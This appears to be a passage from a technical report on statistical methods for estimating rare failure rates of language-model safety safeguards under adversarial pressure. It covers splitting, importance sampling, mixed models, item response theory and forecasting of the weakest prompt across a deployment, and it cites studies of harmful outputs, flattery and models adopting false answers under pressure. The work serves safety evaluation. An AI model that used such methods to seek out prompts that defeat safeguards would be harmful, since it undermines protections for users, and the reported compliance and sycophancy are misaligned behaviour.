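The table compares three curves that share a median of 0 and a failure rate of 25 percent at −1. Strength is measured from the median, so an input with negative strength is weaker than the median one. The Cauchy curve, M(x) = 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, is one of the six that Joseph simulated.

| Failure rate | Probit | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
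| 25% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10% | −1.90 | −2.00 | −3.08 |
| 1% | −3.45 | −4.18 | −31.8 |
| 0.1% | −4.58 | −6.29 | −318 |

Between −1 and 0, the failure rates on the three curves differ by at most two percentage points. But the 0.1 percent threshold is about 70 times as far from the median on the Cauchy curve as on the probit curve.

The Cauchy curve is an extreme case, and a hundred trials at −3.45 would usually be enough to rule it out, because it gives a failure rate of 9 percent there, compared with 1 percent for the probit curve. The probit and logistic curves are harder to tell apart. At −1.90 they give failure rates of 10.0 and 11.0 percent, and even a tester who knew the median and the quartile exactly would need about 3,500 trials at that strength before the difference reached two standard errors. At −3.45 the logistic curve gives a failure rate of 2.2 percent, so a few hundred trials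 would be enough.

Extrapolation also looks more precise than it is, because the standard error leaves out any error from fitting the wrong curve. Suppose the true curve is logistic with a midpoint of 0 and a scale of 1, and the tester splits 1,000 trials evenly between the two D-optimal strengths, where the failure rates are 17.6 and 82.4 percent. A logistic fit estimates x_0.001, the strength at which the failure rate is 0.1 percent, with a standard error of 0.38. But a probit curve through the same two points puts x_0.001 at −5.1 instead of −6.9. This error is nearly five times the standard error, and adding trials at those two strengths does not reduce it.

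Sequential designs that get most of their information from the middle of the curve have the same problem. Broniatowski and Miranda simulated the continual reassessment method, the clinical design mentioned earlier, on an exponential curve with ten rounds of 50 trials. Its estimate of the 10 percent threshold was 13 percent too high on average, but its estimate of the 0.1 percent threshold was 80 percent too low. They explain that almost no failures occur near the lower threshold. Joseph cites two further simulation studies, from 1965 and 1994, that support Wetherill's advice to keep the Robbins-Monro rule close to the median. Even the skewed version of the rule needs some failures in its data.

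A tester can sometimes check the curve's shape easily by running trials at zero strength. For model A from the first section, the fitted probit curve predicts a failure rate of 0.13 percent at zero strength, and the logit curve predicts about 0.7 percent. A thousand trials would therefore produce one or two failures if the probit curve is right and about seven if the logit curve is right. Both curves imply that model A has no 0.1 percent threshold, because it already fails more often than that at zero strength.

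### Testing at the target

If a tester runs n trials at the threshold itself and knows the slope there, the standard error of the estimated threshold is the standard error of the failure rate divided by the slope:

√(p(1 − p)/n) / M′(x_p)

On a logistic curve with a scale of 1, the slope at x_p is p(1 − p), so this becomes 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

| Target failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 trials | Standard error of x_p | Trials needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
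|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.06 | 400 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.11 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.32 | 10,100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.0 | 100,100 |

The last row is optimistic for 1,000 trials, because 37 percent of such runs contain no failures. At low rates, precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Liu and colleagues suggest using about a million samples to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000, which gives ten failures on average and a standard error of about 32 percent of the rate.

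A run without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials to make (1 − p)^n, the probability of n refusals in a row, 5 percent or less:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This comes to 299 trials for a rate of 1 percent, 2,995 for 0.1 percent and about 30,000 for 0.01 percent.

A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of passing this test, which requires no failures in 2,995 trials. A tester can allow one failure by planning 4,742 trials instead, but has to decide this in advance. If they plan 2,995 trials and extend the run to 4,742 only after seeing one failure, a safeguard with a true rate of exactly 0.1 percent would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

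An upper limit on the failure rate also gives a lower limit on the threshold. If the failure rate never falls as strength rises, and the rate at strength 20 is below 0.1 percent, then x_0.001 is above 20. This requires no other assumption about the curve's shape. The tester can repeat the test at 30, 40 and so on, stop at the first strength where the safeguard does not pass, and report the last strength where it did. The chance of reporting a strength that is too high is still at most 5 percent, because that could happen only if the safeguard passed at the first tested strength where its true rate was 0.1 percent or more. The result is a lower limit on x_0.001 rather than an estimate of it, but that may be all a developer needs for a release decision.

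A person can reread the outputs that the judge flags, about 60 of the 2,995 if it wrongly flags 2 percent of refusals. But failures that the judge misses raise the upper limit on the failure rate. If the judge catches 90 percent of failures, a run with no reported failures shows only that the rate is below 0.11 percent. If it catches 20 percent, the same result shows only that the rate is below 0.5 percent.

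### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Broniatowski and Miranda designed a test to find the stress at which an aircraft engine material fails 0.1 percent of the time. They use splitting, a technique that Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 for simulating rare events. Let R be a specimen's fixed hidden threshold. The tester chooses strengths L₁ > L₂ > … > L_m and writes the failure rate at the lowest one as a product:

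P(R ≤ L_m) = P(R ≤ L₁) × P(R ≤ L₂ | R ≤ L₁) × … × P(R ≤ L_m | R ≤ L_(m−1))

The second factor is the share that would fail at L₂ among specimens that would fail at L₁. Each later factor has the same meaning one level further down. Broniatowski and Miranda aim for factors of 20 to 30 percent, which a modest number of trials can estimate. Five factors of 25 percent multiply to about 0.1 percent.

Estimating the rate as a product of factors can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. With 200 trials for each of the five factors, the standard error of the product is about 27 percent of its value. With the same total of 1,000 trials run directly at the lowest strength, the standard error would be about as large as the rate itself.

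To estimate the second factor, however, the tester needs specimens that are all weak enough to fail at L₁, and testing a specimen's strength destroys it. Broniatowski and Miranda propose making weak specimens by deliberately building a spherical flaw into the metal. They assume that specimens with a flaw of a certain size have the same distribution of strengths as the naturally weak specimens. To choose the sizes, they had 27 specimens made with flaws of up to 1.8 millimetres and measured how average strength fell as the flaw grew. But the assumption concerns the whole distribution, and two groups with the same average strength could have very different shares of very weak specimens.

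At each stage, the tester also has to choose the next level by fitting a curve to yes-or-no results, which carry little information. In simulations with 30 trials per stage and ordinary maximum-likelihood fits, the estimates averaged 1,276 when the true value was 469, with a standard deviation of more than 12,000. Broniatowski and Miranda improved the estimates by requiring each new fit to agree with the failure rate observed at the previous stage. In three test cases with a total of 250 trials, the average error was between 22 and 50 percent, and the standard deviation was between 55 and 72 percent. These estimates are still rough, but 250 direct trials at a 0.1 percent failure rate would produce no failures 78 percent of the time.

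### Can a prompt replace a specimen?

Prompts are reusable, so a tester doesn't need artificial flaws and could instead run a large set of prompts at L₁, keep those that failed, and run only those at L₂. If each prompt has a fixed threshold, this samples exactly the right group. But if a quarter of the prompts fail at each stage, 1,000 prompts shrink to 250, then about 62, 16, 4 and 1. The tester has used more than 1,300 trials to learn what 1,000 trials at the lowest strength would have shown. Splitting saves trials only if the tester can produce new prompts that resemble those kept. The new prompts must also follow the same distribution as the naturally weak ones, as was assumed for the flawed specimens.

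Random outputs cause a second problem. Suppose there is only one prompt, and it fails on 25 percent of trials at L₁ and 6.25 percent at L₂, independently each time. A failure at L₁ doesn't change the chance of failure on the next trial, so the tester will still see a failure rate of 6.25 percent at L₂ among the "survivors". Multiplying the two rates gives 1.6 percent, a quarter of the true rate at L₂. The error grows with every stage and makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

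Fixing the random seed would help only if, for each seed, a stronger input never turned a failure back into a refusal. That may be approximately true for a small change to an image. But added tokens change the text the model is continuing, so the same seed can produce an entirely different answer.

### Splitting on a score or on partial outputs

Splitting can also work at a single input strength, with levels defined by a score instead of by strength. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the usual method, adaptive multilevel splitting. The program draws a population of samples, discards those with the lowest scores, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random while keeping them above the current level. It repeats this until the samples reach the score that counts as a failure. It then multiplies the shares that survived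 each round to estimate the failure rate.

One study applied splitting to the activations of small transformers with one to four layers, to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched directly over input text often found no input that produced the token, and so returned an estimate of zero. Splitting on activations returned zero less often, but it drew samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on how good that fit is.

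A safeguard's verdict does not provide the intermediate levels that splitting requires. If 99 percent of outputs get the lowest harmfulness score, even the first level is a 1-in-100 event. The ideal score would be the probability that a partly written output will end in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing this score means solving the original problem, because the score before the first word is the failure rate. Training a separate model to predict the score would require examples of failures, which the tester lacks.

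Liu and colleagues use a rougher signal. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, generates many outputs to the same prompt in parallel and pauses them at set points. At each pause, it sorts the partial outputs into groups, then copies members of small groups and drops members of large ones. Each group keeps its total probability weight, so if a group with a weight of 0.02 grows to ten members, each member gets a weight of 0.002. At the end, the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the outputs that failed.

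This estimate is right on average no matter how the program forms the groups, because the model itself writes every word and the copying preserves the weights. Bad groups only make it noisier. On a story-writing task where about 1 in 80,000 outputs was toxic, sorting by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling. The best version, which sorted by the model's internal activations at first and by the score later, was about twice as efficient. Liu and colleagues report that its average estimate was within 4 percent of a reference value, but the reference came from only about 13 toxic outputs in a million, so it could easily be off by 30 percent.

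They also tested three categories of harmful request on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. The reference failure rates were 2.6, 3.8 and 0.25 percent, and the averages of five estimates had relative errors of 14, 16 and 26 percent. With the same total of 5,120 samples, ordinary sampling has expected errors of about 9, 7 and 28 percent. Ordinary sampling therefore seems good enough at failure rates of a few percent.

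### Rare harmful outputs at a fixed input

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often safety-trained models give harmful answers to requests with no added pressure, which this report calls floor rates for individual prompts. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and drew 10,000 outputs per request from five open models at temperature 1. The benchmark's judge model scored each output from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful output.

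| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B means that the failure rate is probably above zero for about three quarters of the requests. It is not itself a failure rate, because a request counts even if 9,999 of its 10,000 outputs were refusals.

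Even a very accurate judge could create this pattern by mistake with so many outputs. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a model that never failed would still get at least one flag on 63 percent of requests. The Olmo result suggests that this judge makes fewer errors than that. Even if all of Olmo's flags were mistakes, spread evenly over the requests, the judge would be wrong on only about 2 refusals in 100,000. At that rate, mistaken flags could account for at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points, although the judge might make more mistakes on Llama's style of refusal.

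### Reweighting outputs from another model

Drawing 10,000 outputs for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew outputs from a second model, called the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often than the target model whose safeguard they wanted to measure. They then corrected for the difference. For k outputs o₁ to o_k at input strength x, with verdicts y₁ to y_k, the estimate is

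M(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ w_i y_i

w_i = P_target(o_i) / P_proposal(o_i)

The weight w_i is the target model's probability of producing that exact output divided by the proposal model's. If the proposal produces an output 200 times as often as the target does, each appearance in the sample counts for 1/200, so the estimate is right on average. This requires the proposal to be able to produce every harmful output that the target could produce.

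In an invented example, the target fails on 0.1 percent of trials and the proposal on 20 percent, and every harmful output has a weight of 0.005. In 500 outputs from the proposal, about 100 are harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.5, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.001, the target's true rate. The standard error is about 9 percent of that rate. The tester would need about 125,000 outputs sampled directly from the target to match this precision.

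In practice, the reduction in samples was smaller but still useful. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000. They found a similar advantage when they measured flattery and invented facts instead of harmful answers, and it was greatest where those behaviours were rarest.

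The comparison with direct sampling leaves out every request for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful output, so it cannot show whether importance sampling estimated a substantial rate for any of them. It also cannot check very small estimates, such as the rate of 5 in a trillion estimated for one request on Phi-4.

To calculate the weights, the tester needs the probability that each model assigns to the whole output. A developer can get this for its own model, but outsiders testing a commercial model often see only the text. Angell and colleagues also needed access to the target model's parameters to build their proposal. An outside tester without this access has to use direct trials and the zero-failure limit.

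### When the weights mislead

The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between the two models multiply. If the target's probability is 5 percent higher at each of 200 tokens, the output's weight is about 17,000. A few such outputs can dominate the estimate.

A proposal that rarely produces some kinds of failure is more dangerous. Suppose the target has two kinds of harmful output, each with a probability of 0.05 percent, and the proposal produces the first 20 percent of the time but the second only 0.01 percent of the time. In about 95 percent of runs of 500 outputs, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is around 0.05 percent, half the true rate. In the other 5 percent, a single output with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 1 percent, ten times the true rate. The estimate is right on average, but nearly every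 run gives an estimate that is too low, and repeated runs will usually agree.

Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. Testers often check for unstable weights by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw_i)²/Σw_i², over the harmful outputs. A low value means that a few outputs carry most of the weight, but a high value does not rule out under-coverage, because the formula includes only failures sampled from the proposal.

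Liu and colleagues deliberately produced under-coverage by changing the definition of a failure after sampling. They chose proposals for very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity cutoff and reused the samples. At the lowest cutoff, the two proposal-based methods underestimated the rate by about 60 percent. Weighted ensemble sampling was off by at most 14 percent, because it always draws from the original model. A tester using importance sampling should therefore define failure before choosing a proposal.

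Liu and colleagues also retested Angell and colleagues' method on the three categories of harmful request described above. Its average errors were 31, 44 and 129 percent, much larger than those of weighted ensemble sampling. The proposal used in this retest gave harmful outputs on only 2.3, 1.9 and 0.4 percent of samples, about as rarely as the target model did. A proposal that hardly raises the failure rate cannot greatly reduce the number of samples needed, so the retest probably shows that the method's accuracy depends heavily on choosing a good proposal.

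Yang and colleagues tested their importance sampling method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as certain tokens appearing in the output. For the rarest group, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation needed to build the proposal distribution. But with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, typically 5 percent of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were wrong by a factor of 16 or more. It is also harder to judge whether a long answer is harmful than to check whether it contains a token.

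### From failure rates to a threshold

These methods estimate M(x) at one strength, and a tester looking for x_p has to combine estimates at several strengths. If the failure rate is M_a at strength a, below the target, and M_b at strength b, above it, the tester can interpolate on a logarithmic scale:

x_p ≈ a + (b − a) × (log p − log M_a) / (log M_b − log M_a)

In an invented example, a prompt fails on 0.04 percent of trials at strength 10 and 0.2 percent at strength 20. The formula gives x_0.001 = 15.7. If each rate has a standard error of 30 percent of its value, the threshold has a standard error of about 1.3. Interpolating on the untransformed rates would give 13.8. The assumed shape therefore matters a little, and the tester should estimate the failure rate at another strength near 15. But the error from the assumed shape cannot become as large as in extrapolation, because the threshold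 lies between two measured strengths.

Direct sampling would need about 33,000 outputs to measure the two rates this precisely. With the 10- to 20-fold reduction that Angell and colleagues report, importance sampling would need between 1,700 and 3,300, not counting the work of finding a proposal.

A large error in the estimated failure rate causes a more moderate error in the estimated threshold. In the lower tail of a logistic curve with a scale of 1, estimating the rate at half its true value raises the estimated threshold by about 0.7, and estimating it 16 times too low raises the threshold by about 2.8. The shift is proportional to the scale, so it is larger on a shallower curve.

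The tester could also search for the threshold during sampling, using the weighted verdict in the Robbins-Monro rule:

x_(n+1) = x_n − a_n(w_n y_n − p)

The average of w_n y_n is M(x_n), so the rule still settles at x_p, but its steps are much closer in size. With p = 0.001, a failure moves the strength 999 times as far as a refusal without weighting, but only four times as far with a weight of 0.005, as in the earlier example.

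But the best proposal depends on the strength, and the tester does not yet know which strength is the threshold. *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Efficient Stochastic Root Finding and Quantile Estimation* (2021) addresses this problem for extreme quantiles in general by updating the estimated threshold and the proposal together during sampling. For a language model, using a few fixed strengths and checking the proposal separately at each one may be simpler. If the proposal covers most failures at strength 20 but misses half of those at strength 10, the measured curve will be too steep and the estimated threshold too high.

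At least one of the strengths should be high enough to check the importance sampling estimate by direct sampling. Where the failure rate is 2 percent, 2,000 ordinary trials give about 40 failures and a standard error of 16 percent of the rate. If importance sampling clearly disagrees with the direct result, there is little reason to trust its estimates at lower strengths. Agreement is weaker evidence that those estimates are right, because failures at low strengths may be of a different kind.

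Overestimating and underestimating a failure rate also have different consequences. Parulekar and Liu found that which of their estimators did best depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. Their splitting method often did better when they penalised both kinds of error equally, but a method that tended to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates much more. Underestimating a safeguard's failure rate means overestimating its threshold, and under-coverage usually pushes the estimate in that direction. A cautious tester can use the upper confidence limit for each failure rate instead of the estimate, which gives a lower and safer threshold.

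Any threshold found this way applies only to the exact prompt tested. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, though they also used estimates from many requests to forecast the risk on unseen ones.

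## Variation between prompts and failures across many queries

The strength at which a safeguard fails 1 percent of the time can refer to a particular prompt or to a randomly chosen one. The first is a point on that prompt's response curve, and the second is a point on the pooled curve, the average of the response curves of all the prompts. A developer needs the pooled curve to predict how many harmful answers a service will produce, but the risk from a user who finds a weak prompt and keeps repeating it depends on the thresholds of single prompts.

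### The pooled curve

Suppose each prompt i has a probit curve with its own median threshold μ_i, and all the curves have the same spread σ_w:

M_i(x) = Φ((x − μ_i)/σ_w)

If the thresholds μ_i vary normally between prompts, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_b, the two variances add, as in the first section, and the pooled curve is

M(x) = Φ((x − μ)/√(σ_b² + σ_w²))

In this example, μ = 0, the within-prompt spread is 0.5 and the between-prompt standard deviation is 2, so the pooled spread is √4.25, or 2.06. The table compares the thresholds of a random prompt, the median prompt, and a weak prompt whose median threshold is lower than those of 99 percent of prompts.

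| Failure rate | Random prompt (pooled) | Median prompt | Weak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −4.65 |
| 10% | −2.64 | −0.64 | −5.29 |
| 1% | −4.80 | −1.16 | −5.82 |
| 0.1% | −6.37 | −1.55 | −6.20 |

The pooled 1 percent threshold is −4.80, but the median prompt almost never fails at that strength. About two-thirds of the failures there come from the 0.8 percent of prompts that fail more than half of the time. The pooled threshold therefore reflects the weakest prompts and gives almost no information about a typical one.

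The chance of at least one failure also depends on how the attempts are spread across prompts. At −4.80, it is 63 percent for someone who tries 100 random prompts once each, but only about 4 percent for someone who tries one random prompt 100 times, because that prompt is probably not a weak one.

The pooled curve is a probit curve only if the thresholds vary normally. Suppose instead that 5 percent of prompts have median thresholds of 20, the rest have median thresholds of 80, and σ_w is 5. The pooled failure rate is then about 5 percent at every strength from 35 to 65, so a search for x_0.05 could end almost anywhere in that range. A tester who ran trials only near 80 and extrapolated would put the 1 percent threshold at about 68. The true value is about 16, because the prompts with the lower thresholds cause all of the failures at that strength.

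### A new prompt at each trial

A staircase still works if it draws a new random prompt for each trial, because the probability of failure at strength x is M(x) regardless of earlier trials. But it finds the pooled threshold, which can be mistaken for the threshold of a single prompt. In the example with spreads of 0.5 and 2, a staircase that raises the strength after seven refusals in a row settles near −2.71, where a random prompt fails 9.4 percent of the time. At that strength, the median prompt fails about 3 times in 100 million, and it doesn't reach a 9.4 percent failure rate until −0.66.

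A staircase aimed at the median avoids this error when estimating the threshold, since both medians are 0, but it still overestimates the spread. A curve fitted to its trials has a spread of about 2.06, while each prompt's own spread is 0.5. The tester would conclude that a prompt's failure rate rises from 10 to 90 percent over 5.3 units of strength, when it does so over 1.3.

The opposite mistake is to run a staircase on one prompt and treat the result as a property of the safeguard. The estimate may be very precise for that prompt, but the median threshold of another random prompt would typically differ from it by about 2.8.

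Repeated trials on a few prompts can also make a pooled estimate look too precise. Suppose a tester runs 50 trials on each of 20 prompts, all at strength 0. Two trials on the same prompt get the same verdict 89 percent of the time, so the second adds little information. The standard error of the pooled failure rate is about 10 percentage points, but the usual formula for 1,000 independent trials gives 1.6. If the tester instead ran 1,000 different prompts once each, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

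### A threshold for each prompt

A mixed model estimates both curves from the same data. It has three unknowns, μ, σ_w and σ_b, and treats the prompts' thresholds μ_i as random draws. If trial j on prompt i has strength x_ij and verdict y_ij, the likelihood is

L = ∏_i ∫ [∏_j M_i(x_ij)^(y_ij) (1 − M_i(x_ij))^(1 − y_ij)] f(μ_i) dμ_i

where f is the normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ_b. The integral averages over the thresholds that prompt i might have. At least some of the prompts need more than one trial, to separate σ_b from σ_w.

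The model also improves the estimate for each prompt. If the prompt's own trials give an estimate m_i with standard error s, the model's estimate is approximately

w m_i + (1 − w)μ, with w = σ_b²/(σ_b² + s²)

If σ_b = 2 and a prompt's own trials give a threshold of −4 with a standard error of 1, the corrected estimate is −3.2. This correction matters most when the tester is looking for the weakest prompt, because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually below that prompt's true threshold. Moving it toward the average removes most of the error.

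When prompts differ as much as in the example, adding prompts reduces the standard error of μ far more than adding trials per prompt. With 20 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 0.45, however many trials each prompt gets. With 200 prompts, the limit is 0.14. If the set covers several harm levels, the model should give each level its own mean, because the differences between levels are part of the test's design, not random variation.

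### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, is a close relative of the mixed model. It puts test-takers on the horizontal axis where the mixed model has input strengths. In the version with two parameters per item, the probability that model m gives the safe answer to benchmark prompt j is

1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(t_m − b_j)))

Here t_m is the model's "ability", which on a refusal benchmark means how reliably it refuses. The prompt's difficulty b_j is the ability at which the chance of a safe answer is 50 percent, so b_j is a threshold on the ability scale. The discrimination a_j is the steepness of the curve. A tester can't set t_m as they can x, so the fit has to estimate the abilities and the prompts' parameters from the same table of verdicts.

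Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They removed prompts without valid answers and prompts on which every language model got the same verdict, which left 5,067 prompts. Each language model answered each prompt once at zero temperature, so the fitted slopes describe how verdicts differ between language models and cannot show how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary.

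Discrimination varied by about a factor of ten within each of the eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them. This is indirect evidence against giving every prompt the same σ_w in a mixed model.

The fit also had the overlap problem described earlier, because a prompt that separates the models perfectly has no finite best-fitting slope, so the researchers added priors that favour moderate slopes. They then split the models into two halves and checked whether the 25 most discriminating prompts for one half of the models still discriminated for the other. Without the priors, those prompts kept 28 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. With the priors, they kept 68 and 76 percent.

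A single ability described the models poorly, explaining 47 percent of the variation in their abilities across the benchmarks. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful (the correlation was about −0.7). Benign control prompts are meant to expose this same trade-off.

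Once the prompts' parameters are known, a tester can choose prompts one at a time, much as a sequential design chooses strengths. Prompt j provides information a_j²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe answer, so the best next prompt has high discrimination and about an even chance of getting a safe answer. About ten prompts chosen this way were enough to estimate the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, cutting the cost of running those benchmarks by 97 to 99 percent.

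Most of that saving comes from using only ten prompts, since ten random prompts would require just as little testing. Choosing the ten adaptively reduced the error by 18 to 34 percent compared with choosing them at random. With 25 prompts the reduction was 4 to 21 percent, and with 50, random prompts did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports that adaptive testing works on safety benchmarks, even though discrimination varies widely between them.

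A tester can use these methods to place a new model among known ones, but should not use the adaptively chosen prompts to estimate a pooled failure rate. The methods favour prompts on which the model is about as likely to fail as not, so the raw failure rate on them will usually be far from the rate on the whole set. They are also poorly suited to finding rare failures, because they tend to skip prompts that nearly every model refuses. Such a prompt gives almost no information about ability, but a model may still fail on it once in 10,000 trials.

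Running one of the short tests before and after a long staircase experiment to estimate a threshold would also give some warning if the provider had replaced the model in between. Among 134 of the models, a 40-prompt test could distinguish 99.5 percent of all pairs on at least one benchmark.

### Rewording the same pressure

Prompts can also differ in the text that applies the pressure. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) studied how language models respond when a user wrongly corrects a factual answer, and counted a collapse when the model explicitly adopted the false answer. The experiment is one of the few that systematically vary the wording of a fixed kind of pressure, although it does not measure refusal.

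Two of the researchers each wrote six templates for a single pressure message, and finalized all twelve before seeing any responses. They compared the templates with a standard message on the same 100 questions. The analysis includes only questions that a model had already answered correctly in two wordings, which left 36, 37 and 23 questions for the three models. The table shows the change in the collapse rate relative to the standard message, in percentage points.

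| Model | Mean change | Standard deviation over templates | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | −13.2 | 10.1 | −22.2, +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.3 | 8.1 | −35.1, −8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −29.0 | 13.0 | −43.5, −4.3 |

On Llama and DeepSeek, the standard message produced more collapses than any of the twelve templates. A tester who used only that message would have measured these models at their weakest and might have taken the result as typical. On a probit curve, a fall from 50 to 28 percent, about the average change for Llama, is equivalent to lowering the strength by 0.6σ.

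With so few questions, each one counts for 2.7 to 4.3 points, so the exact spread across templates depends on which questions happened to qualify. The direction of the average change is more reliable, because both writers' templates gave the same direction on every model. The placement of the pressure can also matter. In a separate experiment, Dutta and colleagues moved the same cues to different turns of the conversation. This changed the collapse rate by 27.3 points on the Qwen model but had no clear effect on the other two.

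A mixed model can include wording as a third source of variation, with a variance of its own:

σ² = σ_w² + σ_b² + σ_t²

where σ_t is the standard deviation between templates. To estimate it, the tester needs several templates at each strength. If there is only one template, every threshold belongs to that template, and more trials will not show how far the result would move under another.

### Forecasting the weakest prompt in a larger deployment

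A test set may contain a thousand prompts, while a deployment may receive a billion, so the lowest threshold in deployment is probably lower than any in the test. In the example with spreads of 0.5 and 2, the one-in-1,000 prompt has a median threshold of −6.2, the one-in-100,000 prompt −8.5 and the one-in-a-billion prompt −12. Readers therefore need to know how many prompts a worst-case threshold covers to interpret it.

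Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to extrapolate from the test set at a fixed strength. Their method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, which in the terms used here is its failure probability p_i. It can be informative even if no sampled output was a failure, provided the tester can calculate the probability from the model's token probabilities. The method has four steps:

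1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ_i = −log(−log p_i), which rises with p_i.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share S of prompts that would score higher, from its rank in the test set.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score of the one-in-n prompt, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

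The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three forms. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this form by analogy with the way a language model's error falls during training. The analogy is a reason to try the form, but it doesn't prove that the form applies.

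In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, suppose the fitted line gives a failure rate of 0.01 percent for the one-in-100 prompt and 0.1 percent for the one-in-1,000 prompt. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log p by 0.75.

| One prompt in | −log p | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
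| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A tester could turn such forecasts into a threshold by repeating the procedure at several strengths and finding the strength at which the forecast for the one-in-n prompt equals the target rate.

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that older Claude models would give one specific harmful answer to each prompt. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They were too low 34 percent of the time, versus 72 percent for the baseline.

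Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error alone does not show that most forecasts were close and some were far off.

A smaller test was closer to what a safeguard tester would do. The researchers drew 100 or 500 outputs per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Part of the improvement probably comes from the higher failure rates, since a forecast near one half cannot be far below the true probability on a logarithmic scale.

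They also forecast the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure if each of n prompts runs once:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even when no single prompt fails often, so a low forecast failure rate for the worst prompt is not enough to show that a large deployment is safe.

### When the deployment contains other kinds of prompt

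The method assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. Their deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, because larger ones would have been too expensive to check.

A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), tested the forecast on less uniform prompts. It used real user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The score was the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, so it understated the risk every time. The evidence is limited because the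 score measures only how replies begin and the messages come from one collection.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts, one of which is noise from fitting a line to only ten scores. This noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

Another part arises because the true relation may be curved. The example with spreads of 0.5 and 2 shows this even though all its distributions are normal. At strength −8, the one-in-100 prompt fails about once in 90 billion trials and the one-in-1,000 prompt fails 0.014 percent of the time. Extending a line through these two points gives failure rates of 4.4 percent for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 33 percent for the one-in-100,000 prompt, but the true rates are 13 and 86 percent.

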